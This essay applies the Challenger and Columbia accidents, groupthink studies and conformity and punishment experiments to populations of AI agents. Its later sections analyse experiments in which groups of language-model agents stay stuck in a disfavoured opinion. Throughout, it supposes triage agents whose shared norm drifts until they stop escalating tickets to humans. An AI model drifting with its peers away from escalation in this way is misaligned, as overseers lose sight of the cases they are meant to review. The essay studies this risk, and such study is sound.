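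During the break, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, argued that the booster's approved temperature range started at 40°F, and said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch below it. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold. Although the limit had been written in advance, it did not settle the argument, because the two men disagreed about what it covered.

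None of this reached Aldrich or the other senior officials responsible for the launch. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried but had resolved the matter. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. *Challenger* launched with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C). Hot gas escaped through a field joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

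### How clear was the evidence?

The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. When the managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Somebody pointed out that hot gas had also passed a ring on the October 1985 flight, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that he had seen much more soot, and blacker soot, after the cold flight. Laboratory results were mixed. In one test, a squeezed ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. In two other tests, a ring sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint.

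The Commission thought a better analysis would have revealed the danger. The night before the launch, the managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage and found no trend. A trend appears when the undamaged flights are included. The Commission counted damage on three of twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below.

Those counts match damage to the field joints alone. In the Commission's table of flights, ten of the nineteen warmer flights with recovered boosters had damage in a field joint or a nozzle joint. Cold flights still look worse, but the pattern is much less striking. This fits Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Challenger*, which describes no predictable pattern in the anomalies. It makes sense to look at field joints separately, since they had a different geometry and one of them failed, but an engineer would have had to think of separating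 them before the accident.

The weak evidence does not excuse the decision, however. The normal rule required Thiokol to show that the launch was safe, and nobody had flown a booster anywhere near that cold.

### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the records and found that most of the people involved were following their organisation's rules and norms. For the previous decade, the popular explanations had been managers gambling under pressure or, as Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* recounts, groupthink.

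Her account runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers notice a signal of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They treat it as a problem, analyse it and bring it to a review.
3. The review finds the risk acceptable and records this officially.
4. The flight succeeds, and the decision becomes a precedent for the next one.

Each pass through these steps starts from a slightly looser standard. Production pressure keeps the cycle going. NASA had a schedule to meet, and a redesign would have taken years, so engineers looked for ways to fly safely with the joint they had. Vaughan also points to "structural secrecy", in which the structure of an organization keeps information from people even when no one is hiding it. Specialists know their own part, and reports shrink as they move up the hierarchy, as the 18-page analysis did when it became one page. The people at the top then see too little to form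 a different view.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits the book with popularising the phrase "normalization of deviance". The word "deviance" is slightly misleading, because although an outsider might judge that the engineers and managers had deviated from the original design standard, they were conforming to the one their colleagues now used. An inspector who checked only whether staff had held the required reviews would have found little wrong.

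In *System Effects*, Vaughan points out that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle that came back from every mission with anomalies in many parts, so a burnt O-ring did not stand out. Each decision to keep flying made sense to the people making it, even if it looks wrong in hindsight.

Conformity explains how erosion became normal better than it explains the several breaches of procedure that the Commission found. NASA's rules required Marshall to report its launch constraint to the next level of management, but it did not. Marshall also failed to enter the first erosion in its problem-tracking system. According to Marshall's official history, *Power to Explore*, the Commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard and failed to tell their superiors.

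In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones argues that NASA's managers stopped estimating the probability of fatal accidents during the Apollo programme because the numbers were so alarming, and so accepted a shuttle design with high and unknown risks. If he is right, the starting standard was already poor. Standards still drifted later, since tolerance for O-ring erosion clearly grew between 1981 and 1985, but returning to the original standard may not be enough.

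People have since used Vaughan's phrase in different ways. Columbia Magazine defines it as departures from norms, such as safety protocols, that become ingrained. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for patient safety workers, describes a culture that minimised or dismissed unwelcome test results and likens this to status quo bias. Investigators of the *Columbia* accident used the phrase to mean accepting events that are not supposed to happen. These definitions would classify some cases differently. A nurse who skips a check that colleagues still perform is breaking a norm, but in Vaughan's sense the practice has not become normal until the group accepts it and judges new cases by it. That narrower sense is the useful one for groups of AI agents because it distinguishes a shift in the group's norm from one member's shortcut.

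### Foam strikes and the loss of *Columbia*

The shuttle's external tank held extremely cold fuel, and foam kept ice from forming on it. Design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, because the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. On *Columbia*'s first flight in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had known about the debris in advance.

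The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how this became routine. The largest pieces of foam came from a ramp near the struts that attached the shuttle to the tank. When a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off in June 1983, NASA classified the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that somebody had to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the tiles, but the records did not mention any correction to the foam.

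A much closer call came in December 1988, when debris from a booster left 707 marks on *Atlantis* and knocked off a tile. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander believed hot gas might have burnt through if the plate had not been there. NASA improved the booster material that had come off and continued flights. In June 1992, another large piece of the foam ramp caused the biggest area of tile damage so far. One NASA office closed the case as an "accepted risk" and another as not a safety issue. These labels conflict, since an accepted risk could still endanger the shuttle, but over time managers used them almost interchangeably.

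By 1993, NASA was closing foam cases because it considered the damage "in-family". NASA's definition covered problems that it had previously experienced, analysed and understood. Even performance outside the design limits could qualify, with the programme's approval. NASA was therefore judging new damage against past damage, and this time its official terminology included that standard. The original rule against shedding debris officially remained in force, but according to the Board, no mission ever met it.

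In October 2002, a piece of the foam ramp measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off and gouged a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended opening an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. Managers asked for a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s last. At a review that month, they approved further launches on the grounds that foam had never caused dangerous damage and that the ramp had not changed, although it had. A safety report presented at the same review estimated a 99% chance of no further loss from that area, but the Board later counted seven losses in the 72 missions with usable pictures, a rate of about 10%.

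*Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003. The next day, analysts saw on film that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing. None of their cameras had a clear view of the impact, so the head of the photo group, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to have the military photograph the wing in orbit. Hale agreed and pursued the request on the fifth day of the flight, according to NASA (2013). The Board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers ultimately declined to ask for pictures.

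Engineers had to estimate the damage without them. They used a program called Crater, which the contractors had tested on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, and they estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches. The standard had not moved for everyone, since the contractor's engineers classified the strike as "out-of-family", meaning outside past experience. That classification should have led to a formal investigation team under the shuttle programme's control, but the group that formed had no clear place in the organisation. On the second day, before any analysis had begun, senior managers had already said they did not consider the strike a safety issue.

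Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, later said that she had never learned of the requests. According to the New York Times (2003), she said she spent much of 22 January asking who wanted pictures and found nobody. *Columbia* broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and it is also uncertain whether pictures would have saved the crew. Furniss reports that the Board's chairman acknowledged this uncertainty to Congress while criticising how NASA had made its decision.

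Vaughan worked on the investigation and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents. The Board concluded that inadequate concern about deviations, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure had all returned after *Challenger*. It also found that NASA had again reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the strike was dangerous before they could get the pictures that might have shown it.

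Before *Challenger*, Thiokol's engineers explicitly recommended against launching, and their own managers reversed the recommendation. During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers asked for information, and their requests got lost or lapsed in an unclear chain of command. Despite these differences, in both cases the group's norm had shifted, and so had the standard its reviews applied. The original requirements were still in the documents, but they did not determine whether a shuttle could fly.

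### What happened to the people who objected?

The remaining step is the correction of people who hold to the original standard. The NASA cases are weaker evidence of this than they first appear, and it helps to distinguish overruling those people from punishing them.

Boisjoly lost the argument on 27 January 1986, but the next morning he still had his job and had not changed his mind. He testified that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and decide otherwise. McDonald kept arguing after the teleconference, adding ice on the launch pad and rough seas in the booster recovery area to his reasons for delay. Marshall's managers told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on in an advisory capacity. They discussed the ice and the recovery ships with Aldrich, but apparently not the O-rings.

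Thiokol punished McDonald and Boisjoly after the accident, giving them lesser duties once they had testified to the Commission. Members of Congress protested, and the company then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly went on sick leave that summer and never returned to his old work. Thiokol was retaliating against them for telling outsiders what had happened, not for applying the old safety standard, but the punishment could still discourage the next engineer from objecting.

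According to The New York Times, Rodney Rocha, who coordinated NASA's engineers on the foam strike, said in a television interview after the accident that he regretted not speaking up at a meeting of Ham's team. He remained at NASA.

Ebeling had similar regrets. By late 1985 he believed that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but he told the Commission that he had not raised this with "the right people". According to the Online Ethics Center, he said on television ten years after the accident that he should have done more. An organisation can evidently lose the benefit of its holdouts without disciplining any of them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described organisational barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion".

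These cases therefore only partly support the third link. The dissenters' judgement had no effect on the decision, but nobody retrained them to agree or removed them beforehand. Investigators could later ask them what they had seen, whereas the engineer's adjustment in the triage example leaves no dissenting agent behind.

### An independent technical authority

After Challenger, the Presidential Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each human spaceflight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

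The Board went further and recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, have the sole power to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, a manager in Mulloy's position could not have waived his own launch constraint, and the shuttle's managers could not have decided that the October 2002 foam loss was less than an anomaly. The authority would still consist of NASA engineers, though, and they could still share their colleagues' assumptions.

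A NASA follow-up to the Board's report also advised treating anomalies as problems "until proven otherwise" and considering minority views. But critics in a report published by SpaceRef warned that when NASA struggled to meet a mandatory requirement, it could still change the standard to "best-effort" and appear to have succeeded.

NASA set up the independent authority in 2005 under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to engineers with personal warrants. In 2006 it replaced the warrants with a system that ran through the engineering departments of its centres. Technical authority remained separate from each programme's managers, but was closer to the ordinary hierarchy than the Board had proposed.

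Another dispute about foam arose under the new arrangement in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the next shuttle until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections, overruled them and accepted the risk, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The mission returned safely, and both men kept their posts.

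## How do human groups treat members who hold out?

The engineers who objected to shuttle launches mostly lost the argument and kept their jobs. Two accidents cannot show whether that is typical, because nobody can rerun them with one more objector or a more patient manager. Psychologists and economists have run small experiments of roughly that kind. Groups punished members for behaving well in some of these experiments, and a stubborn minority persuaded part of the majority in others.

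### Groupthink

The best-known theory is groupthink, which the Yale psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971. He wanted to know why capable advisers had approved disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, so he compared these cases with decisions he thought had gone well, including the Marshall Plan.

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lays out Janis's theory of groupthink as a causal chain. It starts with a cohesive group, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient for groupthink. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a favourite option, lacks methodical procedures or consists of similar people. Stress also makes it more likely, especially when members see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

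These conditions produce eight symptoms. Four are attitudes in which the group feels invulnerable, assumes it is morally right, explains away warnings and stereotypes its opponents. The other four determine what happens to a holdout. Members with doubts censor themselves, and their silence creates an illusion that everyone agrees. The others put direct pressure on anyone who objects. Self-appointed "mindguards" shield the group from unwelcome information, so a holdout's evidence may never reach the people who could act on it.

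Janis predicted seven defects in the resulting decision. The group considers too few options and objectives, and doesn't reconsider either its choice or the options it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no plan for what to do if that choice fails.

Janis was describing groups that face a threatening decision under stress, whereas collective norm drift can proceed through years of routine work. A group could drift without showing any of the symptoms he listed, because each small change looks reasonable.

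### What happened when researchers tested it

In laboratory studies, cohesion mattered much less than Janis thought. Esser (1998) reviewed eleven of these studies in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. In one, Flowers (1977) asked student groups to resolve a staffing crisis at a school. Some groups were made up of friends and others of strangers, and some leaders pressed for their own solution while others invited suggestions. Groups whose leaders invited suggestions used more of the available facts and proposed more solutions, but it made no difference whether the members were friends.

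In a 1985 experiment by Leana, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. Courtright's 1978 study gave Janis some support, since cohesive groups disagreed least when the instructions told them to cooperate and reminded them that time was short. Reviewers disagree about what Moorhead and Montanari (1986) found. Esser reports that cohesive groups discouraged dissent more, while Aldag and Fuller report that cohesion increased dissent. A later analysis of nine experiments found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although cohesion may do harm in large groups whose members are bound mainly by liking each other.

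The evidence on leadership has held up better. Groups whose leaders announced a preference early tended to discuss fewer options and go along with the leader. In Leana's experiment, though, members of these groups privately agreed less with the solution. Kameda and Sugimori (1993) found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough. A unanimity rule lets a single holdout block a decision, which gives everyone else a reason to pressure that person.

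Aldag and Fuller gave little weight to the positive results. They pointed out that a leader who shuts down discussion will almost by definition produce an incomplete survey of the options. The experiments also gave students hypothetical problems, and no study had tested the whole model. The case studies were weak because researchers usually started from a known fiasco and looked for symptoms. Some of the symptoms, such as confidence in the decision and pressure to reach agreement, are also common in groups that decide well. An earlier criticism, quoted in a McGraw Hill textbook, was that the theory was a "grab-bag of phenomena" drawn from six cases.

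In one of the fuller tests of groupthink, Park examined 23 of the model's predictions in 2000 and found significant support for two, while seven other results were significant in the opposite direction, according to *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022). Esser had concluded two years earlier that it was too soon to judge the theory, but Park's results make it difficult to defend groupthink as a single syndrome. The narrower claim about leaders and procedures is more credible, and it suggests that a group can silence a dissenter without being close-knit.

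### Was *Challenger* a case of groupthink?

Moorhead, Ference and Neck (1991) concluded from the Presidential Commission's report that the Challenger launch decision was a case of groupthink. They found a cohesive, insulated group whose leaders promoted their own preference, along with all eight symptoms of groupthink and five of the seven defects in decision-making. Esser drew the same conclusion from the same report for a 1995 lecture, but he found all seven defects and only five symptoms. He did not find the illusion of invulnerability, the belief in the group's morality or the stereotyping of opponents.

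Esser and Lindoerfer tried a more systematic method in 1989, coding 88 statements in the Challenger report as evidence for or against some element of groupthink. They found twice as many for as against. In the 24 hours before launch, the ratio rose and then stayed high. Aldag and Fuller objected that the report contained no statements about cohesion, the supposed central cause of groupthink, and that the study did not compare the launch decision with an ordinary one. They also noted that a rising ratio might only show a group converging on an answer, as any group with a deadline must.

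Diane Vaughan's *Theorizing disaster* (2004) explains the same evening differently. She describes a heated, adversarial teleconference among 34 people at three sites, which does not sound like a group under an illusion of unanimity. In her account, the participants were conforming to the culture of their organisation and profession, including its rules about evidence and rank, more than to each other. She also found that, of the fifteen working engineers on the call, only the seven who opposed the launch testified to the Commission. The groupthink studies relied mainly on the Commission's report, so they too presented the dispute as managers against engineers.

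The two theories can describe the same act differently. Marshall's managers did not tell their superiors that Thiokol's engineers had objected. In Janis's theory they look like mindguards, whereas Vaughan attributes such omissions mostly to the organisation's structure and its rules about what people reported upward.

The choice of theory affects the remedy. Janis advised leaders to hide their preferences, invite outside experts and hold a "second-chance" meeting before settling a decision. These steps might have helped on the night of the teleconference, but they would have done less about the five years in which O-ring erosion became normal, because people at a second-chance meeting would have judged the erosion by the same standard. Vaughan's explanation therefore fits the drift better, even if the pressure on Thiokol that evening resembled what Janis described. Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer,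 disliked her version and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

*Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) reports that while Thiokol's staff conferred off the line, people at the other two sites believed the launch was about to be cancelled, and the senior decision-maker at Marshall was making a list of people to call. The engineers in Utah could not see or hear these potential allies and did not know what they believed. After the break, the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected.

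### What one ally is worth

Solomon Asch's experiments suggest how much an ally can matter. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he described asking groups of college students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone chose the wrong line less than 1% of the time. But all except one member of each group secretly worked for Asch, and on twelve of the eighteen rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants, who answered last or nearly last, went along with the group on 36.8% of those rounds. About a quarter of them never did.

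Adding one person who gave the correct answer cut the errors to about a quarter of that level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when the added person disagreed with the majority but gave an even worse answer. The size of the majority made little further difference once it reached three. People seem to have struggled more with standing alone than with the number of people who disagreed with them.

Asch also tested what happened when people lost their ally partway through. If the ally started agreeing with the majority, participants made about as many errors as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less if the ally left the room with an excuse. If the two triage agents that still escalate respond to each other as Asch's students did, one might be more likely to stop escalating if the other were retrained than if it were removed.

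Nearly two-thirds of the answers under pressure were correct, although these results are sometimes taken to show that people blindly follow the group. Bond and Smith's review *Culture and Conformity* (1996) covered 133 experiments in 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Asch's participants faced no penalty for dissenting, and the majority did not argue with them. He once reversed the arrangement by placing a single confederate who gave wrong answers among real participants, and they laughed at him.

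### How groups treat the one who disagrees

For *Deviation, Rejection, and Communication* (1951), Stanley Schachter organised 32 student clubs to study how a majority treats members who disagree. At its first meeting, each club discussed what should happen to a juvenile delinquent called Johnny Rocco. Most members favoured lenient treatment. Three members of each club were Schachter's assistants. The "mode" agreed with the group throughout, the "deviate" argued throughout for the harshest discipline, and the "slider" began with the deviate's position and let the group talk him out of it.

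Members generally addressed far more remarks to the deviate than to the other two, mostly to persuade him. In the cohesive clubs where the case was relevant to the club's purpose, members who ended up rejecting him strongly talked to him more at first and then gave up. Afterwards, Schachter asked everyone whom they would keep if the club had to shrink, and whom they would put on its committees. Members were less willing to keep the deviate, rarely nominated him for the executive committee, and tended to give him the dull job of handling correspondence. They treated the slider much like the mode, so his original disagreement did him little harm once he had given it up.

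Emerson's 1954 replication with high-school students supported the basic result but found weaker rejection, as did *Revisiting Schachter's Research on Rejection, Deviance, and Communication* (Wesselmann and colleagues, 2014). None of these experiments can show whether groups reject someone who is right, because how to treat Johnny Rocco was a matter of opinion.

In one of the four studies in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), Monin, Sawyer and Marquez had participants carry out a task designed to lead them to a racist accusation, then told them about someone who had refused to do it. These participants disliked the person who refused, but people who had only watched did not. The dislike arose largely because participants expected the rebel to look down on them, and it disappeared if they had first written about a quality or value that was important to them. Colleagues who have drifted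 are therefore poor judges of one who has not.

A group may even want to expel its most generous member. In *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members from the Group* (Parks and Stone, 2010), participants shared resources with players whose behaviour the researchers controlled. Participants wanted to remove the player who took more than they gave, but many also wanted to remove one who gave a lot and took little. Some complained that this generous player made everyone else look bad, and others said the player was breaking the group's rules.

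### Punishing people for contributing

Money makes the punishment easier to measure. In *Antisocial Punishment across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 people in sixteen cities play the common-pot game that Muralidharan and colleagues later gave to language models, except that each of the four players received 20 tokens per round. The multiplier was also 1.6, so each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. A selfish player would keep everything, although the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

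In one version, players saw one another's contributions after each round and could then punish anonymously. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Many players punished freeloaders, as earlier experiments had suggested they would, but some also punished people who had contributed at least as much as their punishers. Punishment of these contributors was rare in cities such as Boston and Nottingham and common in others. In Muscat, players punished high contributors about as heavily as low ones.

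Cooperation was lower where people punished high contributors more. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Some of this punishment looked like blind revenge, because players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next, without knowing who had punished them. Punishing high contributors was also more common in societies where people disapproved less of tax evasion and similar offences, and where the rule of law was weaker. The results show that the same power to punish can support cooperation in one group and undermine it in another. However, the differences between societies are correlations across sixteen places, with mostly student participants, so they cannot establish what caused those differences.

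### Enforcing a norm that few people believe in

The people who punish a holdout may privately agree with the holdout. Leana's participants accepted their leaders' solutions with less private conviction. Esser describes McCauley's reanalysis of six decisions that Janis or McCauley had classed as groupthink. McCauley concluded that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, advisers had agreed in public without being persuaded.

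*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) models why such people would pressure others, which is harder to explain than why they would comply. Its simulated population contained a few true believers in a norm and many members who privately but weakly opposed it. Each member responded to how many neighbours were enforcing the norm. Opponents complied when this pressure outweighed their own conviction. If it also outweighed the burden of enforcing the norm, they enforced it too.

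A simplified version shows how the group's structure affects the result. The twenty triage agents form a ring, and each sees only the two nearest agents on each side. Two adjacent agents believe that nobody should escalate, and they enforce this rule by always criticising anyone who does. The other eighteen disagree, but they comply if more than 30% of the agents they see are enforcing the rule, and enforce it themselves above 40%. An agent beside the pair sees two enforcers among its four neighbours, so it starts enforcing the rule too. The next agent along then also sees two out of four, and the rule spreads around the whole ring. If all twenty can see one another, each doubter sees only two enforcers among nineteen, about 11%, and none of the doubters complies.

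Centola and colleagues likewise found that unpopular norms spread through tight local clusters and failed when everyone could see everyone else. Adding a few random long-distance connections made them harder to spread. A committed minority starts the process, so it is capture rather than drift, but doubters do most of the enforcing once it is under way.

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy looked for this behaviour in real people in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). In one experiment, participants rated wines after seeing ratings that seemed to come from fellow tasters. The researchers had arranged these ratings so that honest participants would disagree with the group, and many conformed. One apparent taster gave the honest verdict, and participants then evaluated the tasters. Those who had conformed criticised the honest taster when the others would see their evaluation, but were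 kinder in private. The researchers found the same pattern when people judged an academic text. In a further study, observers were more likely to think that someone sincerely held a norm if that person enforced it.

People can therefore enforce a norm to hide their own doubts about it. This makes doubt look rarer than it is, which increases the pressure to conform. A monitor that counted complaints against a holdout would overestimate how many members had really adopted the new norm.

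### How long a norm outlives its founders

A false norm can persist for a while even if nobody enforces it. In *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition*, Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room appears to move. On their own, people estimated the movement at about four inches. The researchers placed newcomers in small groups with confederates who said fifteen or sixteen. After every thirty judgements, a newcomer replaced one member, until all the confederates, and eventually everyone who had met them, had left.

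The newcomers' estimates stayed noticeably high for four or five generations after the last confederate left. But each generation relied a little on what it saw for itself, and the estimates declined to the ordinary level. MacNeil and Sherif found in 1976 that a more extreme starting norm faded faster.

This is fairly encouraging, because it suggests that a group can recover from an arbitrary standard as its members are replaced. But the newcomers could partly rely on their own perception, and they faced no penalty for disagreeing. A new triage agent that learned what counts as doubtful entirely from the group's old tickets would have less independent evidence to correct it.

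### Why punishment can sustain almost any norm

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out mathematically what happens when disagreement does carry a penalty. Their result is the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

Suppose a group of twenty has a norm that costs each member 1 unit to follow. Members punish anyone who breaks it. Each punisher takes 0.2 from the offender and spends 0.1 doing so. If everyone else punishes, a lone holdout saves 1 unit and loses 19 × 0.2 = 3.8, so it pays to comply. More generally, complying pays as long as:

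(number of punishers) × (harm from each) > cost of complying

The norm is vulnerable because members can follow it without punishing holdouts, which spares them the 0.1 that a punisher loses whenever a holdout appears. If such members do better, they will multiply. Once fewer than five punishers remain, a holdout loses less from punishment than it gains by holding out, and the norm collapses.

In Boyd and Richerson's solution, members also punish those who fail to punish. Someone who declines to punish a lone holdout then saves 0.1 but loses 3.6 when eighteen others punish them. Failing to punish that person is also an offence, and so on. Nobody can gain by refusing to punish at any level, so the norm is stable once it is common.

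None of these calculations depends on whether the norm benefits the group. The same penalties could enforce sharing food, wearing a tie or closing alerts that ought to go to a human. If the norm harms the group, a member's own share of the harm is another reason not to comply, but large enough penalties can outweigh that too. Enforcement is therefore poor evidence that a norm is worth having.

The result applies to norms that are already common. A single punisher among nineteen offenders would lose 1.9 units and take only 0.2 from each, too little to change anyone's mind, so something else, such as gradual drift, has to establish the norm first. The result also depends on people punishing those who fail to punish, and it is unclear how often they do. Kiyonari and Barclay (2008) found little sign of it in a laboratory game. Where people criticise dissenters to seem sincere, as in the wine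 experiment, a norm may not need that extra layer of punishment.

### When holdouts succeed

Minorities sometimes win over members of the majority. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were confederates. When the two called every slide green, the other four said "green" 8.42% of the time, and about a third of them said it at least once. When the two said "green" on only two-thirds of the slides, the other four said it 1.25% of the time, compared with 0.25% in groups without confederates.

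An influence of 8% is much smaller than Asch's 37%, but it came from a minority that was plainly wrong. Moscovici thought the minority had influence because its consistency led others to wonder what it had noticed. A 1994 review by Wood and colleagues found that minorities change people's private views, or their views on related questions, more than their public statements. A holdout may therefore have had more effect than a vote count shows.

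How a group responds to criticism also depends on who the critic is. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson found in 2002 that Australians took criticism of Australia better from a fellow Australian than from a foreigner. Holdouts are insiders by definition, so a group may take a complaint better from them than from an outside auditor. Good procedures can also protect holdouts. Esser describes a study of the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean. The jury met five of Janis's seven conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms. The researchers mainly credited the jurors' methodical approach.

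Even at NASA, objections often succeeded. Vaughan notes that the booster engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s launch had earlier caused a two-month launch delay, and that the flight before *Challenger* was postponed seven times. In her view, the engineers in January 1986 lacked the kind of quantitative case that their colleagues' rules required. They largely accepted those rules themselves, and all but two of the engineers on the call agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade the managers.

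## Can conformity move a population of aligned AI agents away from its values?

Experiments that run the same group of AI agents hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time, show that conformity can keep a group on the side its own members disfavour. Whether it does depends mostly on how sharply each agent reacts to a change in the majority. In most of the experiments, something other than conformity had to put the group on that side first.

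### Fifty agents and two opinions

In the main experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, each group had 50 agents running on the same language model, and each agent supported one of two opinions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others' current opinions, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents did not discuss their choices and had no memory, even of their own last answer. The prompt contained no instruction to agree.

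In experiments with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the outcome depended on both the model and the topic. Groups of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" moved to self-identification. When 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed there. On energy, groups of the same model always ended up supporting renewables, however few agents supported them at the start. Groups running Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B moved to gender self-identification from every starting split.

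These groups count as misaligned only compared with how they behave after an even start. People disagree about the gender question, and six of the pairs were everyday tastes, such as pizza or pasta. The experiments test whether a preference, good or bad, survives when the majority opposes it.

### The response curve

Let m be the balance of opinion in the group. It is 1 if everyone supports the option that the agents favour, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone supports the other option. De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula fitted almost every model and topic. The probability that an agent chooses the favoured option is:

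P(m) = ½[tanh(b(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number b measures how strongly the majority pulls on the agent. At b = 0 the agent ignores the group and picks at random, and as b grows, a small change in the majority has a larger effect on the answer. The number h is the agent's own bias. An agent with h = 0.2 responds to an even split as an unbiased agent would to a 60–40 majority, which is a balance of 0.2.

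Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. The researchers estimated h from answers agents gave after seeing a group's opinions, so it may not reflect how an agent would answer on its own.

### When can a group get stuck?

A group settles when its members' answers reproduce the balance they are looking at. If each agent picks the favoured option with probability P(m), the next balance will on average be 2P(m) − 1, so a steady state must satisfy:

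m = tanh(b(m + h))

If h is positive, the population always has a steady state on the favoured side. It may also have a lasting one on the other side, which is the misaligned state.

To find out when it exists, plot the right-hand side of the equation against m and draw the diagonal line where the two sides are equal. Each crossing is a steady state. Raising h shifts the curve to the left, and the two crossings on the disfavoured side move closer together until they merge and vanish. At that moment the curve only touches the diagonal, so its slope there is exactly 1. The slope at a steady state is b(1 − m²), which gives:

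m = −√(1 − 1/b)

Putting this value back into the steady-state equation gives the largest bias that still allows a misaligned state:

|h| < √(1 − 1/b) − artanh(√(1 − 1/b))/b

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh, and the rule uses the absolute value of h, so it applies to a bias in either direction. If b is 1 or less, there is no misaligned state.

For b = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881. Half of 0.881 is 0.441, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

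An agent with b = 2 and h = 0.2 is inside the limit. When the group is evenly split, it picks its favoured option 69% of the time. A group of such agents can settle with 99% on the favoured side or with about 94% on the disfavoured side. It ends up in the second state if more than about 72% of the agents start on the disfavoured side, and otherwise it recovers. With h = 0.3, the agent would pick its favoured option 77% of the time in an evenly split group, and there would be no trap.

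The stronger the majority's pull, the more reliable an agent can look and still get caught:

| Pull of the majority (b) | Largest bias (h) that allows a trap | How often an agent with that bias picks its favoured option in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

Physicists call such a trap metastable because it lasts a long time even though the members' own preferences go against it. In a finite group, a run of chance answers could eventually end it.

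### How common the trap was

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. The researchers tested the formula on 20 random pairs per model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly predicted which groups stayed there.

The limit also explains why, after the stubborn agents left, groups kept those agents' opinion on some topics but not on others. The gender question was inside the limit. On energy, which was outside it, the group returned to its original position even after much heavier pressure. The agents had no memory, so the only record of the earlier pressure was the list of current opinions that each agent saw.

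The curve kept its general shape when the prompt was reworded, but rewording could move a particular topic across the limit. In larger groups, up to 500 agents, the majority's pull stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. Larger models tended to follow the majority more than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families compared.

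### What a few holdouts would change

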